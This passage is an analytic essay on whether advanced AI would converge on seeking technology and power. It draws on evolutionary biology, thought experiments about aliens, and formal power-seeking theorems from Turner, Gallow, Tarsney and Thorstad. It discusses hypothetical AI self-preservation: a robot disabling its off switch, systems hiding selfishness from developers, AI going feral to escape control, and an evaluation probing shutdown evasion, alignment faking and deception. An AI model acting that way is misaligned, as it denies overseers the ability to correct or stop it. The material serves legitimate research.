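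People who infer from history that any intelligent agent would want technology argue in much the same way. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, explain why counting repetitions alone can mislead. Mimicry of ants has evolved more than 70 times among insects and spiders, and flowers adapted to pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times. But looking like an ant is useful only where there are ants. If ants are an accident of Earth's history, we can't use the number of times mimicry of them evolved here to infer anything about a planet without ants.

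Shared ancestry can mislead in a similar way. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same body types, each suited to a particular small habitat. Because the sea kept the populations apart, some researchers treated the islands as independent replays of evolution and as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal object that the populations all began with nearly the same lizard, which developed in nearly the same way, and that this might be why the same few forms kept appearing. They call this "Gouldian repetition", meaning repetition that depends on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different. Gould's view predicts a lot of this kind of repetition, so examples of it cannot refute his view.

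Powell and Mariscal reserve the term "true convergence" for other cases, and image-forming eyes are probably the best example. Camera-type eyes have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, relatives of jellyfish and even some single-celled organisms. These eyes are built in very different ways but are all subject to the same laws of optics, so a few such cases are stronger evidence than dozens of ant mimics.

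Even with eyes, it is hard to judge how independently different lineages evolved them. Vertebrates and insects both start the growth of an eye with a gene called Pax-6, which they inherited from a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal reply that the gene starts the process but does not determine the form of the lens or retina, so it does not explain why the finished eyes are alike.

They also ask how specific a repeated trait is and how common the conditions for it are. Almost any large, fast swimmer will have a streamlined body because water resists movement, and oceans may exist on many planets. But squid and sharks are both streamlined and otherwise have little in common, so streamlined swimmers on other planets need not resemble sharks in other ways. The convergence thesis involves a similar trade-off. Almost any goal-directed agent will prefer efficient means, but this tells us very little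 about what it will do. The claim that agents will build factories and take all the matter within reach is far more specific, so it needs much stronger support.

Advanced technology has not evolved repeatedly. Blount and his co-authors list hominins, meaning humans and their extinct close relatives, among the forms that evolved only once, along with elephants and octopuses. Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), argues that many humanlike mental abilities are probably common in the universe, but that the abilities behind cumulative culture are contingent and probably rare. In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what the last one knew, and nobody could build a steam engine without it. However, the rarity of these abilities is weak evidence of what other minds would want. An octopus that could not learn from earlier generations would never build a furnace, even if a furnace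 would be useful to it. As with LeCun's orangutans, an animal's circumstances may explain its behaviour just as well as its motives do.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and began growing them in identical flasks with a limited supply of glucose. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, and researchers can revive them to restart a population from an earlier point.

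All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, and many of the same genes changed. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot live on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers grew several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability by generation 65,000, although it would have helped them greatly.

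The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Blount and other researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria taken from generation 20,000 or later. A single rare mutation should have been as likely in the earlier bacteria, so something in the population's history had made the ability more likely to evolve. Later research found that using citrate was slightly beneficial to the original strain, became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and became slightly beneficial again after further mutations.

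Other experiments show how selection can erase the effects of different histories. Researchers took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone and fed them maltose, a different sugar. At first the clones varied greatly in how well they did on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants did about equally well. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species and found that repeated outcomes are common, especially when the populations start out similar. Different outcomes become more likely the longer populations have evolved apart.

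The citrate result shows that populations with the same ancestor and surroundings do not always come to exploit a useful resource within their reach. This is a reason to be careful about inferring that a tool will be adopted because it is useful. But bacteria cannot plan, whereas an engineer who knew about the citrate could work towards using it through several steps that brought no benefit on their own, which natural selection can do only by luck. People can also copy one another, which bacteria in separate flasks could not do, so mounted warfare spread to many peoples even though, like the use of citrate, it began only once.

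### From lizards to societies

Farming and writing began separately in the Americas and in Eurasia, so the American evidence answers Galton's problem well. By Powell and Mariscal's standards, though, the two hemispheres are more like related animals on two Caribbean islands than like squid and humans, because the peoples on both sides of the ocean had the same kind of hands and brains and the same need for food. If human history restarted from the end of the last ice age, farming and states would probably appear again, but that gives us little reason to expect them from a different sort of mind.

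A defender of convergence could borrow the argument about Pax-6 and say that perhaps human drives only start the search for tools, and physics determines which tools people find. The fear of death, for example, doesn't explain why wheels are round. *Are technologies inevitable* similarly suggests that although inventors have explored the enormous range of possible technologies haphazardly, this may not matter if the useful part of that range is small.

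The defender is right that any agent that needs to move heavy loads over flat ground has good reason to use wheels. But the convergence thesis also implies that agents with almost any final goal will have many loads to move, and people may have them only because of human drives. The record of inventions is much better evidence of which tools work than of how many different goals require them.

Comparing societies with species is also difficult because natural selection, as Blount and colleagues note, has no clear counterpart in human history. Conquest destroys some states and spares others, but states, unlike lizards, do not have offspring that inherit their features. However, a farmer who buys a plough has usually thought about what it is for, whereas a lizard does not choose the length of its legs. In that respect, human adoption of technology is more relevant to agents that plan than anything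 in biology is.

Biologists are better off in other respects. They can disable a gene and see whether a trait still develops, but nobody can raise a society without the fear of death. Biologists can also compare lineages that separated more than half a billion years ago.

Even those lineages are not independent in the way that matters most here, because in all of them natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants. Squid and human eyes show that very different bodies can evolve similar solutions when selection favours the same result. An AI system that counts grains of sand would differ from us in its goal as well as its material, and no living thing has evolved under selection for counting sand. Adding other species to the human record therefore increases the effective sample size much more for questions about bodies and brains than for questions about final goals.

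### Would aliens discover what humans discovered?

Philosophers and scientists have long used imaginary aliens to think about minds with histories different from ours. A 1985 collection of essays on extraterrestrials included two that took nearly opposite positions. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1985), a founder of AI research, argued that humans could converse with any aliens willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak", but they are more careful than that suggests.

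The first concerns economy. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent things and goals, break hard problems into easier ones and remember what worked. In Minsky's example, a scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible sets of features. A mind that did not group features into objects would never meet quite the same situation twice, so it could not learn from experience.

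Minsky's other argument, which he calls sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow short lists of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will discover counting long before it finds an alternative.

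Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. Minsky invites readers to invent a number system that leaves out 4. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. After enough changes to keep the system consistent, the result is the ordinary numbers under different names.

This is a good argument that aliens would have arithmetic. It is less convincing for richer ideas, and Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things have many alternatives. Which machines count as simple also depends partly on the notation used to list them, and Minsky used Alan Turing's.

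The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that alien science might be beyond our understanding. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and those who investigate it, so it depends on their bodies, societies and cultural orientation. A civilisation in a dark ocean might know a great deal about pressure and currents and nothing about stars. Rescher adds that the human case shows that natural science is not inevitable for thinking beings. This is a fair use of human history, because even a few human societies without natural science refute the claim that every thinking society must develop it.

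Rescher's conclusion does not carry over directly to technology, because societies without natural science still had boats, bows and ovens. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that aliens might develop technology without any underlying theory. Human smiths made good steel for centuries without modern chemistry. Aliens could have a science that humans would not recognise and still use furnaces to work metal.

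Minsky's argument works well at first for the agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The agent needs numbers, some form of memory and a way to divide the beach into sections, and it has reason not to waste time. Rescher's work suggests that it would learn about sand, tides and counting machines but might never study genetics. The two views are compatible here because an agent's goals determine which problems it has, and physics and mathematics limit how it can solve them.

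Neither argument shows how far the agent would go. The limits Minsky describes give an agent a reason to use its resources well, but not to acquire more. That requires something like Bostrom's argument that further resources could always reduce the risk of a miscount. Minsky has an imaginary critic ask about aliens whose concerns have moved far beyond ours. He concedes that his arguments may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival and about extending their control over the physical world. He hopes only that beings in later stages would still keep account of space and time in ways humans could recognise. He therefore gives a reason to expect an arbitrary mind to share some of our concepts, but he assumes the motives that matter for the convergence thesis.

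Minsky also assumes that his aliens evolved. Meeting aliens who had filled their solar system with machines would give us far better evidence than another human empire, since their biology would have a separate origin. But natural selection would probably have given them a desire to survive and compete, so it could still be a shared cause of their behaviour and ours.

### Natural selection among AI systems

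AI systems could acquire such desires too, if natural selection acted on them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit their features. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three as companies and governments compete, and he expects the result to be selfish systems that seek power.

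Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. The traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated because, when they wrote, human developers decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could design AI weapons.

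Hendrycks could answer that competition will force developers to choose dangerous systems even if they would prefer not to. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made aircraft safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and its makers understand its inner workings less well than engineers understand an aeroplane's. But breeders domesticated animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

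They agree with Hendrycks on one claim. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money over many generations, the systems would probably come to protect themselves and seek dominance. Small differences between them would be enough. Suppose two variants start in equal numbers. One leaves an average of one copy per round, and the other, slightly better at avoiding deletion, leaves 1.1. After 100 rounds, the second would outnumber the first by nearly 14,000 to one, even if neither wanted to survive.

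How likely that is depends on how good human control has to be. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they also warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help it escape. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria similarly leaves the resistant ones alive. This is a serious problem for the comparison with dogs, because a breeder who misses some animals may be selecting for the ones that hide best. In a reply for Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry accepts that the danger is possible but argues that it is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

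Boudry and Friederich also argue that a system that knows what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness from them must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness began. But they deliberately set aside instrumental convergence, which would supply a different explanation. A system that cared only about counting sand might hide anything that could get it deleted, because deletion would end its counting. Natural selection and instrumental reasoning could each lead to self-protection without the other. Boudry considers natural selection better established, since it is known to have produced selfish creatures, while the argument from instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

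If AI systems began to reproduce and compete outside human control, human history would become a better guide to their behaviour, because selection would give them some of the motives that people have and their goals would no longer be arbitrary. After thousands of generations of competition for computing power, they might well behave like rival empires.

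## Mathematical models of agents with randomly chosen goals

No human society or animal has ever had a final goal picked at random from all possible goals. A mathematician can give such a goal to an imaginary agent and work out what it would do when given a choice. Doing this for every goal in some range shows which choices suit most of those goals. We can't learn this from history, however many societies we study. Much of the case for the convergence thesis therefore depends on whether such models support it. They do support a version of it, but they show less about technology than one might expect.

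### A robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to bring somebody a cup of coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, even though nobody has given it a fear of death. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Tarsney traces the line to Russell's 2019 book.

A robot sent to fetch coffee can have a reason to disable its off switch even if its goal doesn't mention survival. Suppose it scores an outcome 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without delaying the errand, doing so raises its expected score to 1, so it disables the switch. The calculation is the same if the goal is to deliver tea or compute a thousand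 digits of pi.

The result depends on the robot caring about nothing else. If it also deducted 0.2 for tampering with its own controls, disabling the switch would score 0.8, and it would leave the switch alone. So the example proves that an agent can resist being switched off without an evolved drive to protect itself, but it doesn't show how many goals resemble the original coffee goal and how many resemble the amended one.

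### Counting goals at a fork in the road

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about how many goals favour one action over another. They wanted to clarify the dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and critics such as LeCun and Zador.

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. A reward function gives each state a number, called its reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that gets as much reward as possible over time.

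Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a road. The left branch leads to A, where the agent must stay forever. The right branch leads to a junction, from which it can go on to B, C or D and then stay there. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, and we know nothing about how it ranks the four places. A comes top in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, and B, C or D comes top in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, the agent goes right three times in four.

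If A is the state of being switched off, three-quarters of the rankings give the agent a reason to avoid it, although none of them includes a wish to survive for its own sake.

The general proof works by swapping outcomes in the agent's ranking. If the agent goes left, A must be at the top of its ranking, and swapping A with B gives a ranking under which it goes right. Each ranking that leads left can be paired in this way with a different ranking that leads right, so left can never have a majority. The same reasoning works in much more complicated environments, provided that what the agent can do on one side includes a copy of everything it can do on the other. At this fork, A can also be swapped with C or D, which is why the margin is three to one. Turner and colleagues leave open whether having more such swaps makes the tendency stronger in general.

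They also define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward functions. If the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one place can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4, because the largest of n such numbers averages n / (n + 1). Going right in the example therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

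Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its scoring. In the position they describe, going left leads to immediate death and a single "game over" state, while other directions can lead to thousands of final situations. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most have nothing to do with winning.

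"Most" in these theorems means most of the ways to rearrange a reward function's numbers among the states. Turner and colleagues take one reward function, list all its rearrangements, and count how many favour each action. The result is the same whichever reward function they start from, so they don't have to assume a particular probability distribution. But they have not shown that the rearrangements are equally likely to occur. They acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

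The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next state compares A with the junction and is equally likely to prefer either, however many places the junction leads to. Keeping options open also doesn't always seem harmful. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would usually avoid immediately breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer possibilities. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

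Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that act optimally in environments with finitely many states. Real systems seldom act optimally and usually observe only part of their surroundings. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold for such systems too, which is plausible for a behavior as simple as avoiding an irreversible dead end.

### Three biases in random desires

Gallow starts with the same question and reaches a much more sceptical answer. He calls his imaginary superintelligent agent Sia and draws its desires, a number for each possible world, at random under three conditions:

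- We expect every possible world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well.
- A world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

He then proves that if Sia makes a single choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With random desires, for example, Sia is as likely to prefer sitting still as inventing the steam engine.

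With three or more acts, a bias appears towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with uncertain results gets a score that averages over many worlds, and averages of random numbers bunch together in the middle. A middling score is seldom the worst of several, but it is seldom the best either. If Sia's liking for each world comes from the same bell curve, the spread of possible scores for an act is proportional to

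√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities the act gives to the various worlds. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds, and 0.1 for an act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability. Suppose Sia must choose between two sure things and an even gamble. The gamble comes out best about 30% of the time and each sure thing about 35%. If the uncertain act could lead to any of a hundred worlds, its share falls to about 25%.

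Gallow proves that with n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. This minimum is 25% for three acts but only about 0.2% for ten, so the bias could matter a great deal for an agent with many predictable alternatives.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*. If it lets someone alter its desires now, it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever prize it currently prefers. Gallow lets Sia care about the alteration itself, so the possible outcomes are *a* with new desires, *a* with the old ones, and *b* with the old ones. If each is equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps its desires two times in three, because two of the three outcomes require keeping them.

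Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's claim is weaker than the one they reject. He shows only that random desires more often favour goal preservation in some simple decisions, and he expects the same in many others.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game, or wait. With ten prizes, today's prize has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia waits nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues found a similar result at their fork.

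A bias towards allowing further choices is different from a bias towards guaranteeing them, so it doesn't follow that Sia wants to stay alive, even though the dead have no choices. Gallow gives a counterexample. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and guarantees its survival, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to start with roulette, other things being equal.

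He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but any given person is still unlikely to say 500,000,000.

### Do random desires favour technology?

Gallow thinks that if Sia's desires are random, we should not consider it more likely than not that Sia would promote technological innovation. He thinks the same about survival, cognitive enhancement and resources. He also sees some reason to expect less innovation than chance would suggest, because the results of new technology are hard to predict and Sia tends to avoid acts with unpredictable results.

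That seems right about inventing things but doubtful about using them. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted where steam power would lead, but people build dykes and granaries because these make the next year more predictable. An agent that wanted to leave less to chance might avoid research and still want plenty of existing machinery.

Jeremy Gillen raised a more serious objection in the LessWrong comments on Gallow's 2023 draft. He pointed out that none of Gallow's examples contains an action resembling technological improvement. Such an action puts an agent in a better position to act later, which a choice between two isolated acts leaves out. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision Sia might face, rather than one in particular (*All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*).

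Gillen then argued that Gallow's equal-odds result makes the wrong comparison. It compares one complete plan with another, whereas believers in convergence compare all the plans that begin with improving technology to all those that don't. Similarly, any two tickets in a raffle are equally likely to win, but someone who holds 900 of the 1,000 tickets will probably win.

He proposed a different model, in which a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent has a million turns to change them. Most actions change a number slightly. The action "improve technology" uses up a turn but makes every later change ten times as large. It seemed clear to him that the vast majority of random goals would favour improving technology early. Gallow answered that two of the biases he had described work against each other here. There may be more plans that seek power, but those plans also leave more to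 chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger. Gillen suggested giving the agent the same number of actions with or without the improvement, so that neither bias would apply.

A simpler case shows what the disagreement depends on. An agent stands at one end of a 100-kilometre road and has ten hours to travel. It can walk at 5 kilometres an hour and get as far as the 50-kilometre mark, or it can spend two hours building a bicycle, then ride at 15 kilometres an hour and reach the other end. If its goal is to finish as near as possible to a randomly chosen point on the road, building the bicycle is better for the half of possible goals that lie beyond the 50-kilometre mark and no worse for the rest.

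Now suppose the agent cares about everything that happens during the ten hours and gives each possible history its own random score. Walking to the 30-kilometre mark and cycling there then get unrelated scores, so one may be high and the other low. If there are as many possible histories with the bicycle as without it, the best history is equally likely to be of either kind. The bicycle no longer has an advantage, because its greater range matters only to an agent that cares where it finishes.

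Gallow's conditions fit the case with a separate score for every history. He defends letting Sia care about its own actions because an agent devoted to calculating pi might not want to take time away from its calculations. That is reasonable, but he also assumes that an agent's liking one world is no evidence of whether it likes another, which is a much stronger condition. An agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach would score two histories alike if they ended with the same correct count, and most of what we ordinarily call goals have this sort of structure. Gillen's objection is a good one for goals about results, but Gallow's doubt about technology seems justified if goals are picked from all possible ways of scoring histories. A defender who says "almost any goal" has to say which of these two sets of goals they mean.

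Gillen was commenting on a draft, but his objection also applies to the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Gallow kept the passage on technology nearly word for word and still illustrates his results with prizes, paperclips and Russian roulette. In the draft he says that Sia's choices can be predicted better than chance, while in the published version he uses the stronger-sounding "better than even odds". Only the draft's wording fits his definition, under which an act chosen 38% of the time from three alternatives counts as convergent.

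### Power that agents would pay for

Tarsney looks for a more general result. His agents move through a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. His "random agent" always picks the path with the highest expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities meet the three conditions he uses to express ignorance about an agent's goals.

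Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose that in one position there are three possible outcomes, and each will happen with probability 1/3 whatever the agent does. In a second position, the agent can either keep those probabilities or raise any one of them to 1/2, which lowers the other two to 1/4 each. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected value is 0.5 in the first position, and it can get 0.625 in the second by making the best outcome more likely.

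Any agent that isn't indifferent would prefer to have the influence, whatever its utilities. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction. When a position only adds some possibilities and removes none, a random agent is only more likely than not to choose it.

It follows that agents will sometimes give something up to gain power. If the position with influence is better by 0.125, the agent should accept a small risk of something bad to reach it. Tarsney also shows how some of Bostrom's instrumental goals fit the definition. A living agent can usually produce whatever would have happened without it, just by doing nothing, so survival only adds possibilities. Free information never removes any either, because the agent can ignore it. He finds the argument for resources somewhat weaker, because the assumption that money or energy helps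 with every goal is quite idealised.

Tarsney admits that these results cover few real decisions, because nearly every choice closes off some possibilities while opening others. He therefore also compares positions by the size and shape of the range of outcomes they offer, regardless of which outcomes it contains. By this broader measure, an agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, and under a stricter condition it is more likely to choose more.

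He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. His proof uses two positions that offer different kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, the agent in the first position can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two sorts of agent.

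| Agent | Can eliminate one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to eliminate because it wants to avoid its single bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers to boost because it wants its single good outcome. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. To know which one a random agent will probably take, we need to know which sort of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from ignorance about its goals.

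The same difficulty arises with technology. A vaccine is more like the power to eliminate a bad outcome, and a space rocket is more like the power to boost a rare good one. Even if nearly all agents wanted some technology, they might want very different kinds, and their tools could have much less in common than the word "convergence" suggests.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can guarantee the outcome it likes best, so no other position can be better for it. Since expected utility changes gradually as options change, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power tempting unless their prospects are already very good or gaining it would require very large sacrifices.

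He expects convergence to tell us less about agents with many competitors, because even the most powerful of them are far from absolute power, and anyone who seeks it takes great risks and gives up the chance of a quiet private life. All the evidence from history comes from agents with many competitors, so it is weak evidence for or against his exception, whether it shows a few ambitious emperors or people whose behaviour is hard to predict from the usefulness of power.

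One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of very deferential friends ordering pizza. Each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Counting goals is not the same as predicting behaviour

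Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goal ("Goal Realization") and what the agent is likely to pursue ("Goal Pursuit"). A theorem showing that something serves most goals does not establish that agents are likely to pursue it, because agents have several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice some for others. The amended coffee robot is an example, because disabling its switch would help it get the coffee but could conflict with its other goals.

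Some people reply that the distinction matters less for a superintelligent agent, which could acquire technology and resources at much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because an agent's desires determine whether it minds spending time on a task, but not how long the task takes.

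Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Human history shows at least that agents can seek power without going that far. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. But states also hold back because conquest is dangerous and expensive, so their restraint is poor evidence of how an agent that could win easily would behave.

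Thorstad's sharpest objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the single state of being switched off with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely among its states but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

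When the fork has one outcome on the left and three on the right, the best outcome is on the left for a quarter of randomly chosen goals. If the left-hand outcome, counting sheep, is split into ten varieties, the best outcome is on the left ten times in thirteen, or about 77% of the time. Most goals now favor the left, although nothing important has changed for the agent.

A defender could reasonably reply that the agent would hardly care which sheep it counted, so the ten varieties should count as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that, if we accept it, we can no longer predict behaviour just by counting the states an agent can reach. We also have to know which differences between states the agent would care about, and that is a fact about its goals.

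His argument about preferring to help an old lady rather than rob her also applies to an agent that prefers to shut itself down. Most rearrangements of the agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but Turner and colleagues do not model training, so their theorem cannot show whether the agent could easily have had those values.

This objection is right about what the theorem proves, and much of it is conceded in the footnote about unequal likelihood, but it doesn't show that real systems will have safe goals. Turner and colleagues warn that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's own optimism depends on training that reliably selects decent values, and whether training will do so is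 also an empirical question.

### Facts about the world and facts about goals

Each of these models combines facts about the world with assumptions about the agent's goals. At the fork, the facts are that the left branch leads to one place and the right branch to three. The assumption is that all 24 rankings are equally likely. If the agent's makers had instead succeeded nine times in ten in giving it A as its favourite, it would go left nine times in ten on the same road.

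We can write the general case as

P(technology) = sum over all goals g of P(g) × B(g)

where P(g) is the probability that the agent has goal g, and B(g) is 1 if seeking technology is its best choice given that goal and the way the world works, and 0 if it isn't. (This assumes that the agent always makes its best choice, which is an assumption about how it thinks.)

The models assume that some actions open up more possibilities than others, but they don't show whether making steel is one of those actions. The historical record can help answer that question. The Comanche found many uses for the horse. Cistercians used water power to produce flour, and Shakers used it to make wooden boxes. The Islamic State made rockets with industrial methods that other people use to make tractors. When people with such different purposes use the same techniques, that is good evidence that the techniques can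 bring about many different outcomes. This evidence is also relevant to machines with strange goals, because physical properties such as the hardness of steel don't depend on the user's goals.

History also shows that technology can take options away. A population that has grown large on farmed grain cannot easily return to hunting and gathering, and the Luddites expected the looms to destroy the value of their skills. Such cases make Tarsney's caution about trade-offs seem realistic, and they count against models that assume every invention only adds options.

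Even this evidence reflects human goals, because people preserved and improved the inventions that helped with things they wanted. A device useful only for counting sand would probably be missing from the historical record. The evidence also concerns what tools do for creatures that have hands, live for decades and need to eat. A plough gives very few new options to a program that searches for prime numbers on one computer, whereas cheap electricity might give it many. The evidence transfers best for very general capacities, such as producing energy and calculating, and much less well for particular tools.

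The only goals we can observe in history are those that humans have had. Two forecasters could agree completely about the world, including that advanced technology is the best choice for any goal that requires rearranging a great deal of matter, and for no other goal. If one believes that 95% of the goals an AI system might have are of that kind, and the other believes that 30% are, they will disagree just as widely about how likely the system is to seek technology. Studying all of economic history would not bring them closer. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about the goals that AI systems acquire.

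## Experiments on AI systems trained on human text

Experiments on AI systems are the most direct test of the convergence thesis because engineers can give a system a goal that no human has ever had and observe what it does. However, most recent experiments use language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If a model resists being switched off, the behavior may come from reasoning that staying on is useful, or from imitating what people say and do.

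### Hide-and-seek without human examples

An older experiment avoided this difficulty. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a point while they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers were scored the opposite way. The agents began by moving at random and improved over many millions of rounds. They could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so, and they had no human play to copy.

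The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. Both teams learned to control objects though their goals were opposite, and neither fear of death nor the habits of human authors can explain it. On a small scale, this supports the idea behind convergence, that training an agent on a goal alone can lead it to take control of objects that help with that goal.

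The hide-and-seek experiment is much weaker evidence about how many goals make objects useful. Baker and colleagues chose the two teams' goals and supplied the boxes and ramps. An agent rewarded for facing north would have had no use for those objects. The teams were also rivals, as human states have been, so much of what each learned was a response to the other.

### InstrumentalEval and the training of OLMo-3

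He, Li and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It consists of 76 written tasks of six types:

- evading shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- running copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- strategically appearing aligned, which means seeming to share people's aims for tactical reasons
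- deceiving people

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used a second language model to score each answer from 0, for no instrumental behaviour, to 1, for a clear case. The "instrumental rate" is the percentage of answers that score at least 0.5. In one task, the model being tested manages a three-person project and a team member falls ill. It must write a progress report for a boss who may replace the model if the project seems likely to fail.

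The scores therefore measure what a model writes when someone describes a situation to it. The published examples use ordinary human goals, such as running a climate conference or improving access to education. None of the six types is about building better tools.

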